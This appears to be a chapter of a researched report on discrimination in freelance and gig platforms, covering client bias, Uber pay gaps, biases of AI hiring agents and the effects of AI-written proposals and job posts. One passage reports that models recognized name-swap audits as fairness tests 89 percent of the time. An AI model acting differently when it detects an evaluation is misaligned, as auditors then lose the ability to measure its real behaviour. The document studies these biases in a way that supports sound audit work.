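The study also covered only workers who still had accounts. If bad treatment had driven some women or Black workers off the sites, the results would make the sites look fairer than they were.

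### Hiring and rating a decade later

Later research found some of the same patterns elsewhere. In the 2025 *Nature* study, non-white workers on the home-repair platform also had slightly lower star ratings. *Unmasking Hiring Bias* (Zheng, 2025) looked separately at how people choose freelancers and how clients rate them afterward.

In the first part of the study, Zheng used a language model to write pairs of freelancer profiles with nearly identical qualifications, ratings and hourly rates. Each name suggested an American or Indian man or woman. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw 1,980 pairs and chose which freelancer they would rather hire.

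| Pair | Who won more often | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| American man and Indian man | American man | 61% |
| American woman and Indian woman | American woman | 55% |
| Indian woman and Indian man | Indian woman | 52% |
| American woman and American man | American woman | 52% |

The preference for American names was statistically significant, but the preference for women was not. A small gender effect is still possible, since the results are compatible with women winning about 47 to 56 percent of such choices.

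Zheng suggests that clients may prefer someone who shares their culture, language or time zone, or may assume that people from rich countries do better work. The experiment can't distinguish these motives. Because names indicated the country, it also can't separate a preference for workers in the United States from prejudice against U.S. residents with Indian names. Both freelancers charged the same rate, so participants who expected Americans to cost more may have seen the American as a bargain. Participants also weren't spending their own money, so real clients might choose differently.

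For the second part, Zheng analyzed 12,799 profiles from Freelancer.com, using software to infer gender from photos. Women had 51 percent higher odds than men of a rating below five stars, and Americans had 38 percent lower odds than Indians. Zheng concludes that clients may treat women fairly when hiring them but judge their work more harshly than men's.

The data don't support that conclusion well, because the analysis of ratings ignores how many reviews each person had. Suppose every job has a 1 percent chance of earning less than five stars. A freelancer with 50 reviews, about the American average in the study, then has about a 40 percent chance of at least one imperfect rating, while a freelancer with 114 reviews, about the Indian average, has a 68 percent chance. Women also had 19 percent more reviews than men. Differences in the number of reviews could therefore explain at least part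 of both rating gaps, even if clients judged everyone by the same standard.

### Country penalties and experience

A country penalty is lower pay or fewer jobs for workers from a particular country than for equally qualified workers from elsewhere. It is hard to measure from pay alone, because workers may accept lower rates if jobs in their own country pay less. A Filipino writer could therefore earn less than an American even if clients didn't care where either lived.

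Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Platform Economy*, tried to account for local wages. They analyzed six months of 2013 records from a large platform, covering about 10,000 hourly writing and graphic-design projects for clients in the United States and Canada. Writers from countries with 10 percent higher wages earned about 3 percent more online. Local wages and the number of competing applicants together explained about 35 percent of the variation in writers' pay. Skill, reviews and discrimination could explain much of the rest.

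If clients use a worker's country as a clue to quality, a verified record should help workers from poorer countries more than others. The researchers found this pattern. Among writers, about 81 more completed projects were associated with 16 percent higher pay for Filipinos and 7 percent for Americans. (The model measures experience in standard deviations, and one standard deviation for writers is about 81 projects, though the paper attributes these gains to a single extra project.) Among graphic designers, experience also helped workers from low-wage countries more, but better ratings and skill tests did not.

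Experience narrowed the pay gap very slowly. Filipino writers averaged $6.20 an hour and Americans $19.50. With those percentage gains, Filipinos would earn about $7.20 and Americans about $20.90. The ratio of American to Filipino pay would fall from 3.1 to 2.9, but the difference in dollars would grow slightly. The average writer in the data had completed 62 projects. Lehdonvirta and colleagues estimate that someone from the lowest-wage country would need around a thousand to earn the same rate as someone from the highest-wage country.

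The researchers also interviewed 107 workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Some Kenyans said clients assumed they didn't speak good English. A Nigerian programmer with almost 250 five-star jobs said clients who contacted him now mentioned his skills: "They don't say, 'Hey, I see your profile, you're a Nigerian.'" These accounts suggest that statistical discrimination explains at least part of the country penalty.

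The pay records support that explanation less firmly. They come from workers with different amounts of experience, so the most experienced Filipinos may be those who were good enough to stay. Experienced workers may also become more confident about asking for higher rates, and some of the remaining gap may come from lower local wages rather than discrimination. The thousand-project estimate therefore doesn't measure how long prejudice lasts, but it does suggest that waiting for workers to build good track records is a poor remedy for most of them.

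### Unequal pay under Uber's formula

Another way to prevent clients from discriminating is for the platform to assign workers. At the time of the 2015 study, TaskRabbit had a feature called Quick Assign that gave a task to any available worker who would do it at a set time and price. Hannák and colleagues suggest that this avoids biased choices by clients, though workers could still discriminate against clients. Uber assigns most of its work in a similar way, and its data show how much inequality can remain.

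Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Men earned roughly 7 percent more per hour than women, although the pay formula didn't depend on sex. The researchers, some of whom worked for Uber, attribute the whole gap to drivers' experience, where they drove and how fast.

Men drove 2.2 percent faster and completed more trips per hour, which explained nearly half the earnings gap, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. They also tended to have more experience, and drivers learn to earn more with practice. *Should Uber modify its driver compensation algorithm*, from Harvard's D3 Institute, reports that 76 percent of women stopped driving within six months, compared with 65 percent of men.

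These findings are good evidence that Uber's formula didn't pay women less for the same work, and some commentators found this reassuring. Mother Jones' *Without Discrimination, the Gender Pay Gap at Uber Is Only 7 Percent* argues that the notable result is how small the gap becomes when an algorithm sets pay and long hours earn no special reward. MEL Magazine agrees that the study found no discrimination but attributes the gap to gender norms that limit women's opportunities.

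John List, one of the researchers, said women face more constraints outside work, such as taking children to school, so they get less experience. He wants policymakers to ease those constraints. The D3 Institute asks instead whether Uber should change its formula to correct the gap.

The disagreement is mostly about whether explaining the gap also justifies it. The study attributes part of the gap to where people drive, but the published abstract refers to "preferences and constraints" over location. A woman who avoids a profitable area because it is far from her child's school is in a different position from one who prefers her own neighborhood or one who fears being attacked. Similarly, women's shorter experience would be a much bigger concern for Uber if women were quitting because passengers harassed them than if they were leaving for better jobs.

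Uber's choice of pay formula partly determines how much more faster drivers earn per hour. Suppose a formula pays $1 per mile and 20 cents per minute. On a ten-mile trip, a driver who takes 20 minutes earns $14, or $42 an hour, while a driver who takes 22 minutes earns $14.40, or about $39.30 an hour, which is 6.5 percent less. If the formula instead paid 50 cents per mile and 45 cents per minute, the faster driver would still earn $42 an hour, but the slower driver would earn about $40.60, or 3.2 percent less.

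Neither formula uses the driver's sex, but the second would reduce the part of the gender gap that comes from speed. It would also give drivers less reason to hurry, because the slower trip would cost 90 cents more than the faster one instead of 40 cents more. Whether the first formula is unfair to women therefore depends on how much passengers benefit from slightly faster trips and whether that benefit justifies the difference in pay, which the 7 percent figure alone doesn't show.

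### Pay that drivers can't predict

Uber has since made its pay harder to analyze. In early 2023, it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The pricing is based on location, time, the chance of cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. A formula like this can leave out sex and race but still use factors closely related to them, such as neighborhood or working hours.

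Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, audited the change using internal Uber records that drivers had obtained under data protection law. The researchers couldn't have scraped this data. The audit covered 258 drivers in the United Kingdom and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. In the year after the change, inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell, waiting times rose and Uber typically took a larger share of fares, with its cut reaching 50 percent on some trips. Inequality between drivers also grew, with a small number earning more per hour and most earning less.

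The drivers were volunteers from a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may not represent all drivers, and other changes in the market could have affected their pay. The researchers, who worked with drivers to choose what to measure, focused on pay, waiting and predictability rather than differences by race or sex. The audit raises doubts about whether Cook and colleagues' results still apply, but it doesn't establish that dynamic pricing widened the gender gap.

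Location and working hours also strongly affect drivers' earnings in Chicago. In *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the city's public trip records. These omit drivers' identities for privacy, so the researchers wrote software that joined nearby trips into plausible working days for imaginary drivers. The imaginary drivers who worked downtown, at the airports or late at night earned the most. In 2023, one group concentrated on the South Side took in only $12.74 an hour, and real drivers would have earned less because this figure includes the platform's cut.

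Racial and gender gaps could arise without anyone intending them if Black drivers are more likely to work on the South Side, or women are less likely to work at night. The Chicago data don't include race or sex, so they can't show whether this happens. An audit like the one in London could, if enough drivers shared their race and sex along with their trip records.

Race may also affect who takes this work and how easily they can leave it. *Introduction to the book* (2026) summarizes a chapter by Sophie Bernard on Uber drivers in London, Montréal and Paris. The drivers saw driving as a way out of the low-status jobs to which race and class had confined them, but competition then worsened their pay and conditions. Comparing drivers only with each other would miss this problem, since a platform could pay them all equally and still depend on people who have few alternatives.

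## How AI agents choose among workers

When the dog groomer hands hiring to an agent, a language model makes many of the judgments that clients used to make. A typical agent first searches the platform for a few dozen plausible designers. Software then combines the job description, the designers' profiles and an instruction such as "choose the best three" into one block of text, called a prompt. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is and uses those probabilities to produce an answer, which may be a name, a score or a yes. The agent then invites someone, or passes the names to the client or another agent.

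When an AI agent chooses among workers, nobody sets how much a late delivery or an unfamiliar name should count. Anything in the prompt can change which worker it picks, including details the client never meant to matter.

### Search, scores and wording

Many search tools turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the profiles whose numbers are closest to the job's. This step can be biased. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Wilson and Caliskan in which three embedding models favored women's names in only 11.1 percent of cases. Many newer chat models slightly favor women, so an agent's search and its final choice could be biased in opposite directions. The second bias would not help a female designer whom the search missed, because her profile would never reach the model that makes the choice.

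An agent's choices can also depend on whether it is asked for a score or a yes-or-no answer. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four models on 210 résumés, some with qualifications removed or added. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes better than yes-or-no answers did. For a software job, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time. A client who relied on those answers would have to interview people who lacked the required skills, and better-qualified workers would have no advantage.

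The same score also means different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a platform switched models but kept its old cut-off, it could reject many workers who would have passed under the old model.

The wording of the job post can also affect whom an agent chooses. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that assertive or caring vocabulary in a post shifted models' gender bias. Inclusive language led some models to favor non-white candidates, and language about cultural fit led some to penalize them. The prompts stated each candidate's group, which a real profile rarely does. Still, an agent that writes the post for the groomer job and then chooses the shortlist could introduce bias at both steps. Models also tend to prefer AI-written résumés,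 as Xu (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*.

### The order of candidates

The models in *Can AI Judge You?* favored the résumé they read last. When the stronger of two résumés came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time.

Other models favor candidates listed first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank four candidates at a time. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places. This effect was small but about twice as large as any effect of race or gender, though that difference could be due to chance.

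Because the direction of the order effect varies by model, a platform can't correct for it by always moving people up or down. It can run each comparison in several orders and average the results. If the groomer's agent prefers Ana when her profile comes first and Ben when his does, it should report a tie. Shuffling the list once before each choice prevents the same person from always benefiting, but order still affects the choice.

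### Taking the first offer

Agents can also favor whoever replies first. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study how agents trade with each other. Customers' agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, and businesses' agents answered their questions and sent offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

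Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the usual price to the customer if it met all the requirements, and nothing otherwise. The agent had to find the cheapest offer that met all the requirements.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller open models. To measure the effect of list position, they showed agents three identical businesses and changed only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the business listed third 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

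The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. Agents favored the first offer. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions, and even GPT-4.1, the least affected, accepted the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third contractor's 13 percent.

Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the agents also chose worse when they had more options, which suggests that they weren't comparing carefully. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance contributed, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

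These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing. The experiment also didn't involve hiring. If agents behaved this way in a labor marketplace, they would reward speed more than skill or price. Suppose the groomer's agent posts the job at 3 p.m. in California. A designer in Los Angeles has software that automatically sends a proposal within a minute, while a designer in Nairobi is asleep. The Nairobi designer might do better work for half the price, but the agent would probably never compare them. Designers who turn off notifications to concentrate would also be at a disadvantage, and every worker would have a reason to buy software that applies instantly.

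A platform could prevent most of this by collecting proposals for a fixed period and then giving them to the agent all at once in random order. The period would have to be long enough for workers who are asleep when the job is posted to send a proposal. Upwork's Uma Recruiter takes up to six hours to return its matches, which may be too short for that.

### Stereotypes learned from past hires

An agent that remembers how earlier hires turned out can form prejudices that weren't in its training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game that psychologists had developed for people. The player recruits for an invented city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player sees a job, such as doctor or janitor, and chooses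 among four applicants, one from each group. The player earns a point if the hire succeeds, but doesn't know that every applicant has a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

Researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago measured how strongly human and AI players steered each group of workers into its own kind of work. Random hiring scored 0.25, people scored 0.84, and leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models generally did worse than older and smaller ones. OpenAI's o3 was the most extreme of 15 models, according to *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026).

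The game has four types of job, so each type comes up about ten times. Suppose a player hires a Tufa applicant for the first medical job and keeps choosing Tufa applicants for medical jobs until one fails. Applicants from every group succeed 90 percent of the time, so the chance that the first nine all succeed, and Tufa applicants get all ten jobs, is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. Favoring one group doesn't hurt the player's results, so they give no sign of a problem, and the other groups never get a chance to show that they can do the work equally well.

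Upwork uses clients' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to refine later recommendations. If the groomer liked two designers from Poland, an agent that learned from those ratings might start to favor Polish designers. But the game's applicants differed only by group, whereas real designers have reviews and portfolios. In a second experiment, about where to settle refugees, most models relied less on ethnicity when they also had information on people's age and education. Irrelevant details such as hair color reduced this reliance less. Useful information should therefore weaken these stereotypes in a marketplace, but some models may still rely on them.

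Telling the models to be fair had limited effect in the hiring game. An exploration bonus, which rewarded hiring from groups that had held few jobs of that type, brought almost every model's score below that of random hiring. Wu and colleagues caution that such a bonus could reduce successful hires if success rates really differed between groups, for example because of education.

### What audits of race, gender and age found

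Researchers usually test a model for discrimination by changing only the name or another sign of identity on an application, a method borrowed from field experiments. Keita and colleagues report that in one field experiment, with more than 83,000 applications to large American employers, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

Four studies of how AI models evaluate job candidates reached conflicting results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call each applicant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between two candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, while Keita and colleagues asked for salary estimates.

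| Audit | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from 2023 to 2026 | GPT-3.5 favored white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Later models showed no clear gap or favored Black names (by up to 3.0 points) and women (by up to 5.8) |
| Bone and colleagues | Ten, released in 2025 or later | Models tended to favor Black, female and younger candidates |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | No demographic gap remained after correction for the number of tests |
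| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Every model estimated higher average salaries for men, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Racial gaps varied by model |

The age of the models explains part of the conflict. Only the 2023 model in Gao and colleagues' audit favored white and male names, and the most recent OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Keita and colleagues tested some older models.

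A model's bias also depends on what it is asked. GPT-4o-mini slightly favored Black names in Gao and colleagues' callback decisions, but in Keita and colleagues' study its pay estimates were on average $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. A model could therefore recommend a woman as often as a man and still suggest paying her less. On a marketplace where agents propose rates, a 2 percent gap would lower the proposed pay for a $5,000 contract by $100.

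Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptions, along with the names, titles and pronouns. Male versions included words such as "decisive", and female versions included words such as "empathetic". Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of names, titles and pronouns, these accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

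Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among profiles of varying quality. Only 2 percent of the models' explanations then mentioned such a test, and the hiring rankings still showed no detectable racial gap. This is the best evidence here that recent models treat names roughly equally, though the study couldn't rule out very small gaps.

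A model that shows no average gap between groups can still score individuals inconsistently. *Can AI Judge You?* found no overall penalty for Indian surnames linked to disadvantaged castes, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same software résumé a score of 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". The researchers selected such examples after the scoring, and the differences favored each group in some cases. They don't amount to discrimination against a group, but a 23-point difference could still keep a person from getting the job.

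Older candidates faced the most consistent penalty. All ten trained models that Bone and colleagues tested were 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points less likely to choose candidates aged 45 to 58 than those aged 22 to 35. A freelancer's profile can reveal age through a graduation date, as these résumés did.

All four audits used résumés for ordinary jobs, without the photos and star ratings that clients see on marketplaces. None measured the country penalties that Kenyan and Filipino freelancers face.

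### Whether instructions or training remove the bias

Telling a model not to discriminate doesn't work reliably. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates.

Further training can remove one bias and add another. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave well. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after this further training. IBM's Granite 4 went from being 6.5 points less likely to choose Black candidates to 1 point more likely, but it also went from no age gap to a 10-point penalty for older candidates. Further training made the treatment of older candidates worse in eight of the ten models.

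The trained models also gave more weight to qualifications, which is a clear benefit. A platform that retrains its agent to fix a racial gap should test it again for age and gender gaps before using it.

Removing names doesn't fully remove gender bias either. In Keita and colleagues' study, descriptions associated with men raised salary estimates even when the name and pronouns stayed the same. If a platform hides a designer's name but leaves client comments such as "so warm and caring", those comments could still affect the pay the agent estimates for her.

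### Several agents in a row

Some systems divide hiring among several agents. One might search, another interview and a third decide. Small differences in pass rates between groups can then compound. If each of three stages passes 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of another, 73 percent of the first group and 61 percent of the second get through all three.

Final hiring rates can also look fair when the process wasn't. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built committees of AI agents that played roles such as recruiter and hiring manager. Three agents screened each candidate, and three others made the final decision. The agents expressed more suspicion of candidates with a career gap in their private assessments and requested more skeptical checks on them, even though these candidates' hiring rates didn't fall much. A designer who took a year off to care for a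 parent might have to answer more questions to get the same job.

The researchers then gave the agents new instructions, such as to ask for job-related evidence before treating a career gap as a risk. This reduced the study's combined measure of unfair treatment by 72.3 percent and changed the hiring rate by only 1.86 percentage points. The researchers devised the measure themselves, and it relies partly on spotting keywords. The agents also requested the extra checks but did not carry them out. Still, the result gives platforms a reason to keep a record of each stage, because an agent that receives only a summary may treat an earlier agent's unverified concern as a fact.

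### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Platforms often leave the final choice to the client, who could in theory notice and correct an agent's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do this. They asked 528 participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, either without AI or with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The candidates included equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men.

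HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or advice from a neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preference, whichever group it favored. When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time.

The participants weren't spending their own money, and because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI didn't lead to worse hires. A client with more at stake might check more carefully. But overriding the AI can be harder on a marketplace. Participants could still choose someone the AI hadn't recommended, while the groomer may never see the designers who missed the shortlist.

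The groomer also makes too few hires to notice a pattern. Suppose an agent always recommends white designers over equally good non-white ones. If a fair agent would recommend a non-white designer half the time, it would recommend five white designers in a row only 3 percent of the time. But a groomer who buys one website a year would need five years to see five recommendations. The platform, which handles thousands of hires, could find the same pattern in a day.

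### When every client uses the same screener

Human clients make different mistakes, so a designer whom one client wrongly rejects may get a job from another. If many clients rely on the same model, they all make the same mistakes about the same workers. This is called monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy.

Suppose a good designer applies for ten jobs, and each client's screener wrongly rejects 30 percent of good designers. If the ten screeners make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the designer is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten clients use the same screener, and it always gives the same answer about a given designer, the chance is 30 percent. Good designers average three wrongful rejections in both cases, but with the shared screener, 30 percent of them get ten and the rest get none.

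Real models fall between these extremes. Bone and colleagues had ten models compare pairs of candidates and counted someone as shut out if at least nine usually preferred the other person. If every model had tossed a coin, about 1 percent of candidates would have been shut out. The actual rate was 5.6 percent with the base models and 17.3 percent with the trained versions. With the trained versions, 20.1 percent of older candidates were shut out, compared with 14.5 percent of younger ones.

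Much of this agreement came from the models getting better at recognizing qualifications, so the 17.3 percent includes many people who were a weaker match and isn't an error rate. But if ten clients each prefer the slightly better of two designers, the other can be left with no work, even if they would have done the job well. The models were also fairly small, and the profiles were much shorter than real ones, so the rate on a platform like Upwork could be quite different.

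The main argument for a shared screener is that one audit can find a fault and one repair can fix it for everyone, while ten separate screeners would need ten audits. Suppose a repair cuts the shared screener's error rate from 30 to 5 percent, while separate screeners stay at 30 percent. Good designers who apply to ten clients would then average 0.5 wrongful rejections with the shared screener, compared with three with separate ones. But all ten clients would still reject 50,000 of the million good designers, compared with about six if the screeners were separate.

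This argument also assumes that someone with access to the data will look for the fault. Checking each model separately isn't enough, because two models can each have a modest error rate and still reject the same people. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how much different firms' biases overlap.

A platform could also get a second opinion on the workers its screener rejects. If a second model wrongly rejected 30 percent of good designers but its mistakes were independent of the first model's, both models would reject only 1.5 percent of good designers, compared with 5 percent for the first model alone. The real improvement would probably be smaller because trained models tend to agree. A platform would therefore need to choose a second model that makes different mistakes, or have a person review some of the rejected profiles without seeing the first model's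 answer.

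## What applications, job posts and interviews reveal once AI produces them

Even a good screener can only judge the evidence it receives. On freelance sites, that evidence has included the proposal, a short letter a worker writes for one particular job. Language models can now write these letters in seconds, so a good letter is weaker evidence about the person who sent it.

### How a proposal can show ability

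In economics, a signal is something an able worker can send more easily than a less able one. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence. A signal works as long as able workers find it worth sending and others don't, even if it isn't useful in itself.

Suppose the dog groomer's job post mentions that customers must be able to book two dogs at once. Lena, an experienced designer, needs 10 minutes to write a proposal tailored to this requirement. Max, who has never built a booking page, would need 40. Both value their time at $12 an hour, so a tailored proposal costs Lena $2 and Max $8. Either would make a $100 profit from the job, and tailoring raises the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5. Lena therefore gains $3 by tailoring, while Max would lose $3, so he sends a standard letter. The groomer can correctly conclude that the tailored proposal came from the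 better designer.

With a language model, either designer can produce the same proposal in one minute, at a cost of 20 cents. Both now send one, and the groomer can't tell them apart. Lena could still spend 10 minutes writing hers, but the groomer wouldn't know.

Price matters more when clients can't tell applicants apart. Suppose Lena asks for $500 and Max for $400, and the groomer would value Lena's website at $800 and Max's at $600. If the groomer knows this, they hire Lena and come out $300 ahead. If they can't tell the two apart, they expect a $700 website from either, so they hire Max for his lower price and come out only $200 ahead. Max gets the job Lena would have had, and the groomer is $100 worse off.

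### Proposals before and after ChatGPT

Proposals on Freelancer.com seem to have worked this way until late 2022. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs on the site, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post. Questions about tailoring counted double, and near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no points on those questions. Click records, available for most workers, show that before ChatGPT they took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a post and applying.

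In that period, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one. If hired, they were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Clients valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $25.67 reduction in the bid.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 out of 18 for tailoring, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that 62 percent of eligible workers had tried the tool and that it helped write 17 percent of all cover letters. Other workers may have used ChatGPT without the site recording it.

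By spring 2024, the value of the same relative improvement in tailoring had fallen to $14.85. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted this, but clients can't see that time.

The number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterward, and each application's chance of success fell by 55 percent. A worker therefore had to send more than twice as many applications to win the same number of jobs. Applications became easier to write, which probably contributed, though the market may have changed in other ways too.

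To estimate who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, as Lena does, so they struggled to compete on price. Average wages fell by 5 percent and workers' total gains by 4 percent. Clients' gains rose by less than 1 percent, because lower prices roughly made up for worse work.

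This simulation probably overstates the loss of information, since clients in 2024 still gave tailored proposals some weight. It also leaves out any improvement that AI makes to the work itself. Its estimates of workers' ability come from their bids and the effort they put into proposals, so the results depend on effort being a good guide to ability.

### When writing help makes workers easier to judge

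AI writing tools can also help clients recognize good workers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people who signed up to a large online labor market in June and July 2021. Half got a tool that pointed out spelling, grammar and style problems as they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site. The tool came before ChatGPT and didn't write anything for them.

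Workers with the tool were 8 percent more likely to get hired. Those who were hired earned 8.4 percent more per hour than hired workers in the control group, or 10 percent more in the version published in *Management Science*.

Clients' private ratings were almost identical for workers with the tool, at 8.84 out of ten, and workers without it, at 8.835. If correct spelling had been a signal of ability, the tool would have led clients to hire worse workers and rate them lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing mainly helps clients understand what a worker can do. They didn't measure whether the extra hires came at other workers' expense.

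This result is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's. A spelling checker makes a worker's own account easier to read, while a proposal generator can produce signs of careful attention that the worker never gave. Before ChatGPT, clients on Freelancer.com paid for such signs, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear evidence that clients paid for more general qualities, such as good English and a professional tone.

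Language help also makes competition fairer for people who write in a second language. *Levelling the playing field*, from the National University of Singapore's research institute IREUS, describes a study of Upwork by Cao and Li that supports the idea that generative AI reduces native English speakers' advantage. A designer in Manila whose awkward English used to hide good work could benefit from the same tools that lost Lena the job.

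### More job posts, but no more hires

Clients send signals too. A long, detailed job post used to suggest that the client was serious, because it took time to write. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024) reports a summer 2023 experiment on AI-written posts, with 181,962 people who were starting their first job post on a large online labor market. Some were offered a language model that could turn a sentence or two about the job into a full draft, and about three-quarters of those in this group who posted a job used it. The rest wrote their own posts. The table shows the results over about two weeks, scaled to 1,000 clients in each group.

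| Per 1,000 new clients | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who published a post | 248 | 304 |
| Clients who hired someone | 48 | 48 |
| Applications from workers | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Applications per client who hired | 84 | 109 |

AI drafts produced 56 more posts but no more hires, so the share of posts that led to a hire fell from about 19 to 16 percent. A platform that reported only the number of posts would make the tool look like a success. Workers sent 25 more applications for every client who hired, which would take 250 extra Connects if each application cost 10, as in the groomer example.

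One reason is that the tool attracted less committed clients. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, some only wanted to see who was available. Clients who were offered a draft also interviewed fewer applicants per post. The other reason is that the drafts were more generic. A client who needed a programmer with four years' experience in particular languages might get a post asking for an experienced go-getter with a background in software.

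The drafts also made it harder for workers to identify serious clients. They were all about the same length, and the posts that clients had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

The tool cut the time clients spent writing a post from 8 minutes to 4.5. Clients from countries where English isn't the main language benefited most. The tool increased their chance of publishing a post by more than it did for other clients, and their posts drew nearly two more applications each. But workers turned down more of their offers. In a later version of the paper, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) estimate that the losses per post were six times the value of the time clients saved.

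The tool used GPT-3.5. A newer agent could write more specific posts by asking the client questions first, but posting would still be easy for clients who don't really intend to hire. Emma Wiles suggests charging clients between 10 cents and a dollar to use such a tool, to discourage those who aren't serious.

### Less weight on credentials and more on price

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that clients came to rely less on degrees, past jobs and reviews in the types of work most exposed to AI. Clients might be expected to rely on these more, because they are harder to produce with AI than a proposal. The study covered 49,610 Upwork workers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026.

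One study used four kinds of information to predict how many contracts a worker would get each quarter: self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. It measured the contribution of each kind by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging the change in the prediction. It then compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed work, such as translation, and in unexposed work, such as audio production.

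| Change in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work | Whole period since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of description, credentials and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The 7.8 percent figure doesn't show by itself that clients cared less about credentials. The contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when contracts fell by 7 percent, the contributions had to fall by about as much in total. Better evidence is that price became more important and every other factor became less important. In exposed work, contracts also shifted toward cheaper workers, and people with strong profiles lost more of their advantage.

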